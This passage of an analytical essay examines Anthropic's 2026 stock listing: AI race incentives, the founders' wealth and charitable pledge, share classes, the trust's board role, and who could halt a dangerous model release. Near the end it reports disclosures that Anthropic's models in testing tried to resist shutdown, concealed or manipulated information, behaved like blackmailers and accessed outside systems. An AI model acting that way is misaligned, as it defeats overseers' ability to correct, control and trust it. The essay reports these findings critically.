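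| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Preferences that Anthropic's statements imply |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival slows down | 1 | 2 |
| Both slow down | 2 | 1 |
| Both race | 3 | 3 |
| It slows down and its rival races | 4 | 4 |

In the right-hand column, Anthropic does best by doing whatever its rival does. If all developers had these preferences, reliable inspections could be enough to sustain an agreement to slow down, because each would want to slow down once it knew the others had. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains by racing even when it knows its rival has slowed down, so an agreement also needs penalties, or at least a credible threat that the other developers will start racing again.

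Nobody outside Anthropic can directly observe whether it races reluctantly or because it wants to win, and it behaves the same way in either case as long as its rivals race. The listing gives critics a new reason for doubt because investors have now paid for growth, and employees can watch the value of their shares change every day. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) reports critics' view that the listing will test Anthropic's commitment to safety. The founders hold a majority of votes on general shareholder matters, which protects Anthropic against some of this pressure, but not against the founders' own wish to win.

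Small sacrifices that a developer makes alone would be better evidence than statements, and developers have made some. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training after a series of safety incidents. These pauses show that a company can stop temporarily without waiting for a treaty, though a brief pause to investigate an accident is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the lead.

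Anthropic has probably made its competitors somewhat more careful and the AI race somewhat faster. It is very hard to say which effect is larger, but the second seems likely to grow as Anthropic gets richer, unless its influence helps bring about binding rules.

### Whether AI is coming regardless

The claim that powerful AI is coming regardless combines an easy prediction with a much harder one. The easy one is that other companies would build similar systems if Anthropic disappeared, and they plainly would, since OpenAI and Google already have models of roughly the same quality. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic had shut down that summer, the most advanced models might have been delayed by months, but hardly by years.

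It is less clear what would have happened if Anthropic had never existed, because competition from Anthropic may have pushed OpenAI and Google to move faster for years. Amodei also helped start the current race before he founded Anthropic. He oversaw much of the work at OpenAI that made its early language models larger and more capable, so the founders can't attribute the race entirely to other people.

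The prediction that nobody could stop or greatly slow all the developers together is harder to assess, because it can't be checked in advance and believing it can help make it true. A developer that thinks its rivals will never slow down has little reason to slow down itself, and its rivals can then point to it as proof. In September, Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis, who lead four competing companies, publicly agreed that they wanted a slower pace. This weakens the prediction, though the agreement didn't commit any of them to do anything.

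Anthropic doesn't need the strongest version of the claim that AI is "coming regardless," and Amodei doesn't seem to hold it. He thinks people can change the pace of AI development but can't stop it. This position is more reasonable, but it raises a new objection. If a few extra years would make AI safer, a company that shortens the wait by even a few months does some harm, although the technology would have arrived eventually.

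Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, pressed this objection in December in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thought making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so such a slowdown would probably need an international agreement. He wanted developers to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that they were serious, while the US tried to negotiate. He would have them resume only if the talks failed and China was determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

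Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in a passage that Lifland quoted. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. Lifland also takes the danger from China seriously in his plan, so they differ mainly about how much time safety needs and whether pausing first would help the negotiations or waste the American lead. Neither can prove his case, but Lifland's plan has the advantage of testing whether an agreement is possible before assuming that it isn't, though some of the lead would be gone if the test failed.

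Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Favaro and Clark had written in June that a credible pause needs a stated trigger and someone to judge whether it has been met. The same standard should apply to one company's promise to stop, especially when the people who would make that judgement own so many of its shares.

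## How much the founders gain and what they have pledged to give away

Anthropic's listing made its seven co-founders very rich on paper, with stakes worth about $140 billion in total at the offering price. They have pledged to give away 80%, which would leave them with about $4 billion each. The accusers are therefore right that the founders gained a great deal, but it is much less clear that they acted for the money.

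### The founders' shares

In *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, Lichtenberg (2026) took each founder's holding on 30 September from the ownership table in the S-1. Each founder then sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering. The table values their remaining shares at the $83 offering price and at $81.91, the closing price on 24 November.

| Founder | Shares before the offering (millions) | Shares left (millions) | Value at $83 | Value at $81.91 |
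|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Brown | 244.2 | 240.8 | $20.0 billion | $19.7 billion |
| Chris Olah | 242.9 | 239.5 | $19.9 billion | $19.6 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | 242.4 | 239.0 | $19.8 billion | $19.6 billion |
| Jack Clark | 242.3 | 238.9 | $19.8 billion | $19.6 billion |
| Daniela Amodei | 241.4 | 238.0 | $19.8 billion | $19.5 billion |
| Dario Amodei | 240.6 | 237.3 | $19.7 billion | $19.4 billion |
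| Sam McCandlish | 231.8 | 228.4 | $19.0 billion | $18.7 billion |
| All seven | 1,685.5 | 1,661.9 | $137.9 billion | $136.1 billion |

These values are slightly too high, because just under 1% of the shares are options that the founders still have to pay to exercise. At the first day's close of $97.17, the seven founders' remaining shares were worth about $161 billion. Totals of nearly 500 million shares and $48 billion for all seven are far too low, and are close to what Dario and Daniela Amodei own between them.

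An eighth person, Benjamin Mann, has been at Anthropic since the beginning, and people often call him a co-founder. Anthropic does not count him as one in the S-1, so the filing's ownership table and its account of the founders' pledge do not include him.

Most of this wealth existed before the listing. In the spring, private investors paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share, which made the founders' stakes worth about $99 billion. The offering price added about $41 billion. The comparison is rough because the private investors received shares with extra rights, but it suggests that the listing mainly made the founders' existing wealth easier to spend.

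Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, valued Amazon's and Google's stakes at about $316 billion combined, more than twice the founders' total.

### What the founders sold

The founders have received only a small part of their wealth in cash. Anthropic (2026) reported in its closing announcement that existing shareholders had sold 23,648,646 shares in the offering. This is exactly seven times the 3,378,378 shares that each of the seven founders sold, so no other existing shareholders sold. The founders received about $280 million each, or $1.96 billion together. Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before costs from the offering and the private placement, which is more than was reported on listing day because the banks used an option to buy another 147 million shares.

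The founders apparently chose to sell 3,378,378 shares each because they wanted $250 million apiece in cash. Anthropic first marketed the shares at $70 to $78, and at the midpoint of $74 that number of shares comes to almost exactly $250 million. Strong demand then raised the price, which gave each founder another $30 million.

Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, made the sale look like a reaction to the falling share price, though he conceded that nobody can determine the founders' motives. The dates don't support this reading, because Anthropic had named all seven founders as sellers in October and the banks set the price before trading began. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) makes the better criticism that the founders got a fixed price, while most of the public could buy only after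 trading opened at $111.50. Anyone who bought at that price had lost 27% by 24 November. But the founders didn't receive the opening price either, and they kept about 98.6% of their shares, which fell along with everyone else's.

A lock-up, an agreed waiting period that keeps heavy selling from pushing down the price after a listing, limited how much more the founders could sell. Theirs lasts for up to 365 days from 18 November 2026, and ends sooner if Anthropic publishes its results for the third quarter of 2027 within that time. They can sell 29% of their shares after about 180 days, in mid-May 2027. At $81.91 a share, that portion would be worth about $39 billion, twenty times what the founders sold in November. What they do with it will be much better evidence of their intentions than the November sales.

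### What employees gained

Anthropic's employees and founders held shares worth $430 billion at the close of the first day of trading. The founders held $161 billion of this, and other staff held about $270 billion. In Fortune, Fore (2026), *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, reported the $430 billion as an overnight gain. The rise in the share price from $83 to $97.17 added only about $63 billion to the holdings of staff and founders together, and all of that gain had gone by 24 November.

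Other estimates fit this reading. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) counts about 1.8 billion employee stock options, with an average exercise price of $2.91, and 1.1 billion other share awards, and values them at just over $270 billion at the first day's close. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) gives $232 billion for about 5,300 employees, which is roughly the value of the same holding at the offering price.

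That works out at about $44 million per employee, but the average is misleading. The investment firm Hill estimated that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million, and about 600 of those held more than $100 million. If so, the typical employee has about $10 million. The estimates come from a model because Anthropic doesn't publish what each employee owns.

Employees could sell sooner than the founders. Novaknown reported that staff and some other insiders could sell 10% of their locked-up shares from the first trade, and that employees could sell another 35% after Anthropic's results for 2026. For at least the next few months, an employee who thinks Anthropic should slow down may therefore stand to lose a lot of money if it does.

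### The promise to give away 80%

Anthropic said in its S-1 that all seven founders had pledged 80% of their personal equity to philanthropic causes. Dario Amodei had already set out the pledge in his January 2026 essay on the risks of AI. He worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and argued that people getting rich from AI had a duty to do something about it.

The founders' pledges are not legally binding. The S-1 describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, as quoted in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The founders have set no deadline and named no recipients. They could give to charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other philanthropic vehicles, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). A founder could keep the promise by giving the full pledged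 amount to malaria charities next year, or by leaving shares to a family foundation in a will decades from now.

The Associated Press valued the pledge at $112 billion. If that is 80% of the founders' holdings, their total holdings are worth $140 billion, and they would keep $28 billion, or an average of $4 billion each. This calculation assumes a share price of $83 and includes the shares that the founders sold in the offering. The table shows the results at other prices.

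| Share price | Founders' holdings | Pledged (80%) | Kept (20%) | Kept per founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $58.90 (private round, spring) | $99 billion | $79 billion | $20 billion | $2.8 billion |
| $83.00 (offering) | $140 billion | $112 billion | $28 billion | $4.0 billion |
| $97.17 (first close) | $164 billion | $131 billion | $33 billion | $4.7 billion |
| $81.91 (24 November) | $138 billion | $110 billion | $28 billion | $3.9 billion |
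| About $75 (after a further 8% fall on 25 November) | $127 billion | $102 billion | $25 billion | $3.6 billion |

The $112 billion has not yet been set aside for charity. Selling that many shares at once would push the price down, and the shares may be worth far more or far less by the time the founders give them away.

American tax law reduces what such gifts cost the founders. They paid almost nothing for their shares, so a founder living in California who sold $100 worth could owe about $37 in federal and state taxes. If the founder gave the same shares to a charity, neither would owe tax on the gain, and the charity would receive the full $100. The founder could also deduct the gift from taxable income, but for shares given to a public charity, the deduction can't exceed 30% of the donor's income in a year. The donor has five more years to deduct the rest. A founder whose only income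 was the $280 million from the offering could deduct at most $84 million that year, about 0.5% of a $16 billion gift. Most of the tax savings would therefore come from avoiding tax on the gain.

The founders could also give away most of their shares without losing their say in the company. According to Sataua, a founder who has parted with up to 98% of their original Class A stake still has a say in how the founders' controlling share votes.

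### Whether the pledge answers the charge of greed

The founders made their pledge months before Anthropic filed to go public and before the October attack, so it was not a reply to either. They also divided the company almost equally among themselves, which Quiroz-Gutierrez called unusual for a Silicon Valley startup. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could probably have demanded a much larger share, and someone who mainly wanted to get rich would have had good reason to do so.

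He also seems to have started giving. According to Lichtenberg, 4.6 million of the shares Amodei votes are in donor-advised funds, so he no longer owns them. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gives up the money for good and usually takes the tax deduction immediately, then recommends grants from the account over time. Amodei's shares there were worth about $377 million on 24 November, more than he received from selling shares in the offering, but only about 2% of the total he would have held without the gifts.

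However, a revocable promise costs the founders nothing until they carry it out, and other billionaires have been slow to carry out theirs. Fortune (2026), reporting on the founders' announcement, recalled criticism of the Giving Pledge, a campaign started by Bill Gates and Warren Buffett, most of whose signatories had not yet followed through. The lock-up may prevent Anthropic's founders from handing over most of their shares now, but it probably doesn't prevent them from signing a binding commitment to do so later. They may have good reasons to wait, such as not yet knowing which causes will matter most, but they could still bind themselves to the 80% and choose the charities later.

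Even a completed gift would be limited evidence of a founder's motives. A person can live about as well on $4 billion as on $20 billion, so a founder who wanted to be extremely rich could still give away $16 billion of a $20 billion fortune without much pain. Many ambitious people also care more about winning, or about being the ones who build a world-changing technology, than about money, and we would learn little about those motives from a gift.

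I think the most reasonable reading is that the founders wanted to be rich but were not trying to get as rich as possible.

### Who decides where the money goes

Some critics would object even if the founders gave away every dollar they promised, because the founders, whom nobody elected, would choose the causes. More than $100 billion is enough to change which diseases researchers study, which charities grow and which ideas about AI get a hearing, even if none of it goes to politics. The public would also bear part of the cost. If the founders would otherwise have sold the shares, they could avoid about $40 billion in tax on $112 billion, money that elected governments could have spent.

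Hana Ivanhoe of the anti-poverty organisation Oxfam America told Fore that listings like Anthropic's were making a few people richer "at the expense of everyone else". She was also worried about unequal power over the effects of AI. Charity does little about that, because the donors are still the ones building the technology.

Defenders of the founders can answer that keeping the money would also give them power and help fewer people. Private donors can pay for things that voters neglect. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) quoted the philosopher Peter Singer, who saw a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. Most of the world's poorest people live outside the United States and have no vote on how it spends its taxes, so a larger American budget might do little for them.

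How far the objection holds depends on how the founders give. If they put their shares into foundations they run, they will keep most of the power that the critics object to. They would give up much more of it by giving money outright to independent charities or directly to poor people. They haven't chosen recipients, so they could still do either.

Anthropic has set up a separate Public Benefit Fund with 846.8 million shares, worth about $69 billion at $81.91 a share. The company could use it to support nonprofits or to pay particular groups of people directly, including workers affected by AI. The shares come from the company, not the founders' stakes, so the fund does not replace their pledge. It also raises the same question about power, because Anthropic wholly owns it.

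### Bernie Sanders's tax on AI shares

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders released a bill to share the gains by taxing the largest American AI companies once, at half the value of their stock. The companies would pay in shares, which would go into a new public investment fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026).

An independent commission would manage the fund and could block company decisions that it thought would hurt Americans. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) puts the fund's estimated value at $7 trillion and its first annual dividend at 5%, or about $1,000 per person in the country. *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) adds that the fund would also pay for housing and other public needs. If the $7 trillion is half of the companies'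 value, they are worth about $14 trillion in total, so the bill must reach well beyond Anthropic and OpenAI.

If Anthropic had 16.9 billion shares and paid the tax by issuing another 16.9 billion to the fund, the public would own half the company and every existing shareholder's percentage stake would halve. If Anthropic's value stayed at $1.4 trillion, the public's half would be worth $700 billion, and the founders' stakes would fall from $140 billion to $70 billion. The founders would give up less than they have pledged, but the public would receive about six times as much as the pledge promises to charity, because Amazon, Google, employees and ordinary investors would also give up half their stakes.

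That breadth is also a weakness, because pension funds that bought shares in November would lose half their stake in the company along with the billionaires. Investors might also refuse to fund new American companies if they expected the government to take half of each successful one. Sanders could reply that the tax happens only once, but this would reassure investors only if they believed Congress would never repeat it.

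The companies would certainly challenge the tax in court. The US Constitution requires Congress to divide a "direct" tax among the states by population, which is practically impossible for a tax on shares. Supporters would have to persuade judges that the tax was not direct, and the Supreme Court has not settled how far Congress can tax wealth.

Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter, so it has no profit to contribute to the dividend. To pay 5% a year, the fund would have to sell some of its shares or depend on more profitable companies.

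The bill could backfire on people who want AI development to slow down. Every American would own part of the industry and receive a payment that depended on its success, so voters might resist rules that lowered its value. The commission is meant to deal with the dangers by blocking harmful decisions, but its members would also manage $7 trillion of shares in the AI companies they might need to restrain. Norway has had a similar conflict for decades, because its oil revenue pays for public services while its governments try to limit climate change.

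The bill doesn't appear to have moved forward since June. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the new Congress, which makes a hearing more likely, but President Trump could veto the bill if both chambers passed it.

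## Who controls Anthropic after the listing

Anthropic's seven founders own less than a tenth of the company but hold a majority of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose members own no shares, elects most of the board, and the founders' votes don't count when it chooses its directors. Press accounts often mention only the founders' majority or only the trust's role, so they seem to conflict. The listing shifted power to the founders, mostly from Anthropic's investors. The general public had no say over the company before the listing either.

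### Five classes of share

A share usually gives its owner both a stake in the company's value and a vote. Anthropic separated the two by creating five classes of share, which it describes at the front of the S-1.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Slice of the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
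| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few specified matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

Anthropic has a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote no matter how many other shares the company issues. Founder LLC owns that share, and its seven members decide by majority how to vote it. Four founders who agree can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined, including the other three founders, even if Dario Amodei is one of those three.

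The founders also own about 1.66 billion Class A shares, which is probably more than a tenth of that class. When all seven vote together, they have roughly 55% of the votes or more. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amodei also votes shares belonging to two charities, under agreements the charities can't revoke. These shares make little difference while the founders already have a majority.

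Founder control is common among technology companies. Of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Founders usually get shares with several votes each, and lose votes as they sell. Class F, by contrast, keeps its 50.1% even if Anthropic's founders sell or give away nearly all their shares.

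If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to ordinary shareholders. On a yes-or-no question, this could happen only if a founder had left or abstained, because seven votes can't tie. Otherwise, as Anthropic warned investors, Class A holders' votes will rarely affect the result.

### Who elects the directors

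The trust elects four of the board's seven directors and can remove those four. Class F and Class A holders elect the other three, so in practice the founders choose them. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of these three seats, and Anthropic had not named the third director as of September, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters report.

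Four trustees were in office at the time of the S-1. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Under the rules Anthropic published in 2023, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

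The trust's majority on the board is less secure than its four seats suggest. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, noted that filling one of those seats requires additional approval, so the trust may be unable to fill it alone. One of the four was empty in early October. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, reported that Jay Kreps had resigned in May and that the trust had not replaced him. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie. If that rule survived the listing, Amodei and the founders' two other directors can win a vote against the trust's three while one trust seat is empty.

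Some accounts of the trust are wrong or too simple. Tangermann wrote that Anthropic created it to give the founders voting control, but Class F serves that purpose. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says that the trust can stop company decisions, but it can generally do so only through the directors it elects. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out Anthropic's statement in the S-1 that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

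Because the trust alone elects most of the board, Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independent directors. Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations and corporate governance, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust's power to elect directors was meant to make the board more independent of management, but it has allowed an executive onto a committee that would normally exclude her.

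### How founder control or the trust could end

Founder control ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three members for 90 days, so at least five of the seven founders would have to lose their places. A founder can lose their place by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. Ya Libnan reports that the count includes the founders' successors, so control may outlast some of the founders.

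Once Class F ends, ordinary shareholders will decide general votes and elect a minority of the directors. The trust will still choose the majority, and that right has no expiry date. The board will also switch to staggered three-year terms at that point, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, so outside shareholders would need several years to replace the directors they can elect.

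Removing the trust is harder to plan for because it depends on Anthropic's employees, whom outsiders have mostly ignored. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Employees vote through Class E shares. Before the S-1 appeared, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described Class E as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Rijo found that employees lose these shares if they join a rival.

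The founders therefore can't abolish this check by themselves, but employees are an imperfect safeguard. Some have criticised Anthropic publicly, and many joined because they worried about AI. They also depend on management for their jobs and held about $270 billion in shares at the first day's close. In a dispute over a delay that was costing Anthropic money, they would have strong reasons to side with the founders.

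A Harvard Law analysis in June 2026 warned that investors could veto Anthropic's safety mission. The warning had a basis, because Anthropic's 2023 rules let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The listing has made an investor revolt much less likely to succeed, since outside investors can no longer win a general vote if the founders are united against them. The danger now comes from the founders and employees acting together, though outside investors may become a threat again when Class F ends.

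### Who could stop a dangerous model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model and promised it to customers, but one of its safety researchers thinks it is too dangerous to release.

The researcher can warn about a model but can't stop its release. According to Sharma, a group called the Frontier Red Team tests each model before release for abilities that would help cyberattackers. Anthropic then decides case by case whether to release the model, delay it, restrict access or withhold it from general use. For example, it gave only selected users access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills.

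Under Anthropic's safety policy, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of that policy, then decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether the release plan is sound. If they agree with the researcher, Anthropic doesn't release the model, and outside shareholders can't force it to. Otherwise, the researcher needs support from the board or the trust.

Both bodies must approve a release only when the argument for it relies heavily on the idea that Anthropic's model adds little to the risk that other companies' models already create. The trust can then veto the release. This could be important, since the argument is close to Anthropic's reason for building advanced AI. But management prepares the risk report, so it has a good deal of influence over how heavily the report appears to rely on that argument. The veto also comes from a company policy that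 Anthropic wrote and has revised several times, which makes it easier to change than the charter.

In all other cases, the researcher would have to persuade the directors. Delaware law puts a company's board in charge of its business, so a majority could order a delay or dismiss Amodei as chief executive. The founders couldn't use their shareholder votes to stop the four directors they don't elect from dismissing him. At Meta, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to choose the whole board.

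But there seems to be no written rule that the board has the last word on a release. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit one. A safety and risk committee helps oversee the models, and its two members in October, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both came from the trust's side of the board. The committee has no publicly stated power to halt a release on its own.

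OpenAI's rules are clearer on this point. Its chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to release. But under an agreement with California's attorney general, a safety committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can halt the release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. At Anthropic, halting such a release would probably require a majority of the full board.

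If the board sided with Amodei, the trustees could replace some of their four directors with people who would vote to stop the release, but the model might launch before they had done so. Anthropic could still withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but it could not undo harm the model had already caused. The founders and employees might also respond by overruling the trust.

Outside shareholders could do little to stop the model's release, even if all of them opposed it, because the founders would outvote them and shareholder resolutions on such matters usually only advise the board. They could sell their shares, which would hurt the founders and employees financially but wouldn't stop the release. They would have just as little power to force a release that the directors had refused.

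They could also sue to enforce the trust agreement, but an investor or group must first have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year, and must keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. Such a stake would be worth roughly $100 billion, so only an alliance of very large investors is likely to qualify. An investor who first bought in the offering couldn't bring such a suit before November 2027. The trustees, the company and the founders' LLC have their own rights to enforce the agreement, but in this example they may be the ones the outsiders want to sue.

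### What the law requires of directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the company's stated public purpose. Delaware law doesn't rank the three. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

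Courts also give directors wide discretion. If directors are informed and have no personal conflict, their decision satisfies the duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Directors could therefore delay a very profitable model for safety reasons without breaking their duty to shareholders. They could also release a risky one if they had weighed the danger against the benefits and the likely behaviour of competitors, so the law does little to make directors careful if they don't want to be.

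Since the listing, many more shareholders can sue over this duty. While Anthropic was private, shareholders needed to hold 2% of the shares between them to bring a case, or about $19 billion worth at the valuation from the spring funding round. Now they need $2 million worth, or about 24,400 shares at the 24 November price.

Thousands of investors probably meet this lower threshold, including many pension funds, and smaller shareholders can combine their holdings. The campaigners urged pension funds to boycott the offering. A fund that does so avoids financing Anthropic but gives up the chance to sue the directors for neglecting the public. Such a suit would still be hard to win, because the court would not judge whether the directors had made the best decision.

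Someone who owns no shares can't use this law, even if Claude has harmed them. They could still sue on ordinary grounds such as negligence, but only over their particular injury, not to make directors serve humanity.

Delaware also requires public benefit corporations to report to shareholders on their purpose at least every two years, and Anthropic plans to do so annually. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) sets out five goals, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone, and ends with comments from the trust. Outsiders can check the company against the report, but Anthropic chose the goals and assessed its own progress, so the report is closer to a detailed self-appraisal than an audit.

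### What changed with the listing

The trust already had the right to elect four of the seven directors before the listing. The listing mainly changed the position of the founders and investors.

| | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' special votes | None | 50.1% on general matters |
| Directors elected by the trust | Four of seven | Four of seven |
| Other directors | Two elected by common shareholders, one by voting preferred shareholders | Three elected by Class F and Class A, so by the founders in practice |
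| Trust agreement | Secret | Public |
| Shares needed to sue over the public benefit duty | 2% | 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less |

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that extra votes for Anthropic's leaders were new. Investors with voting preferred shares could previously elect one director, Yasmin Razavi. They lost this separate right, and the founders gained the power to fill all three seats outside the trust's control.

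"Power grab" poorly describes how this happened, because Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. New investors could read the rules before they bought. But the critics are right that the founders now have more formal power than they did when the company was private, and that people affected by AI who own no shares had no part in the decision.

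The listing also made Anthropic more open. Previously, outsiders could only guess how shareholders might dissolve the trust, because the agreement was secret. Anthropic published the agreement with the S-1, along with its arrangements with the founders, so critics can now examine the rules they object to.

### Whether to trust the founders and trustees

Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks that the trust and the founders together hold the real power. In comments to The Verge that Tangermann repeated, she said that people must decide whether to trust them to weigh society's interests properly. The voting rules support her view of who holds power, since no other group can reliably win a vote against both, except the employees on a few matters.

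Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has low hopes for the trust because it can't make day-to-day decisions. That is a fair reason not to rely on it in an emergency, but he understates what four board seats can do if the trustees choose firm directors early and support them. It is harder to tell whether the trustees would use that power. There is no public sign that they have ever overruled Anthropic's management.

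The socialist magazine Jacobin criticised the choice of trustees in November, and there are reasonable grounds for concern. The founders helped to pick the first trustees, and those trustees and their successors have chosen the later ones. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August to become an Anthropic executive. His move doesn't show that he had been too friendly to management, but trustees who might want a job at Anthropic have a reason to avoid a fight with it. Barring trustees from such jobs for a few years after they leave the trust would be an easy improvement.

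Another weakness is that none of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". In its defence, people like Bernanke have established reputations and don't need Anthropic's approval. They can also take advice on technical questions. But a trustee who can't judge a risk assessment independently will often have to choose between experts, many of whom work for the company.

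Lipton also said that Anthropic's need for money would be the real limit on its good intentions. The contracts published with the S-1 partly support this. Rijo reported that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. Google's Class N shares give it no vote on releases, but a delay that caused Anthropic to miss revenue targets could put that funding at risk.

For now, though, Anthropic could afford to delay a launch. Sharma suggested that companies test whether they could survive a 90-day delay. Even losing all its revenue for a quarter, which delaying one model would hardly cause, would cost Anthropic only about 7% of its October cash and November fundraising combined. Lipton's warning will become more serious as Anthropic's computing commitments fall due. In the meantime, pressure to release models is more likely to come from competition and the share price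 than from a shortage of cash.

The case for shielding the founders from investors is strongest when safety is expensive. Anthropic warned buyers that its leaders might make decisions that reduce the value of the shares, and such decisions would be much harder to make if shareholders controlled the company. The founders have already given up some revenue, for example by choosing not to build image and video generators.

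Shareholders don't always favor short-term profit, however. Activist shareholders pressed Meta for years over children's safety, while Zuckerberg's votes protected management from them. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue. If Anthropic's founders became less careful, Class F would protect them from responsible investors in the same way.

Giving the power to an independent board doesn't solve the problem. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, it let the brand keep a separate board to protect its social mission. A dispute over the brand's sales in Israeli-occupied territory later led seven US states to divest almost $1 billion of pension holdings. Law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that the board's members could do as they liked, however much it hurt Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed."

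OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took him back within days. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. The episode is still a warning for Anthropic's trustees, because a board that loses the staff's support may be unable to enforce its decision. Anthropic's founders and employees might not even have to threaten to leave, since they could use their votes.

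Anthropic could reduce this risk while keeping its founders protected from shareholders. Its charter could allow either the trust or the board's safety committee to halt a release, and require management to publish its reasons if it overrides a safety objection.

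## Whether Anthropic is gambling with humanity's future

The charge of gambling contains three claims: that advanced AI could be catastrophic, that Anthropic makes a catastrophe more likely, and that it exposes people to this risk without their consent. Anthropic accepts that the danger is real but denies adding to it on balance. Nobody can prove that denial right or wrong, though outside evaluators found in November that Anthropic was probably speeding up the process it has warned about most. The public never agreed to the risk, so the dispute over consent is whether Anthropic's reasons excuse imposing it.

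### What Anthropic told investors about the danger

The best-known warning in the S-1 is milder than most summaries of it. In the full sentence, which Direct Message News quotes, Anthropic reports that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity without proper safeguards, particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic doesn't say there whether it agrees, or how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

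Anthropic was blunter about its existing models. It said that in testing they had shown "attempts to resist shutdown, conceal or manipulate information" and "behavior resembling blackmail", and that the most capable ones could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to build chemical or biological weapons. Because these statements are about Anthropic's own products, they come much closer to an admission than the famous sentence does. Anthropic has also disclosed incidents in which its models got into other organisations' computer systems.

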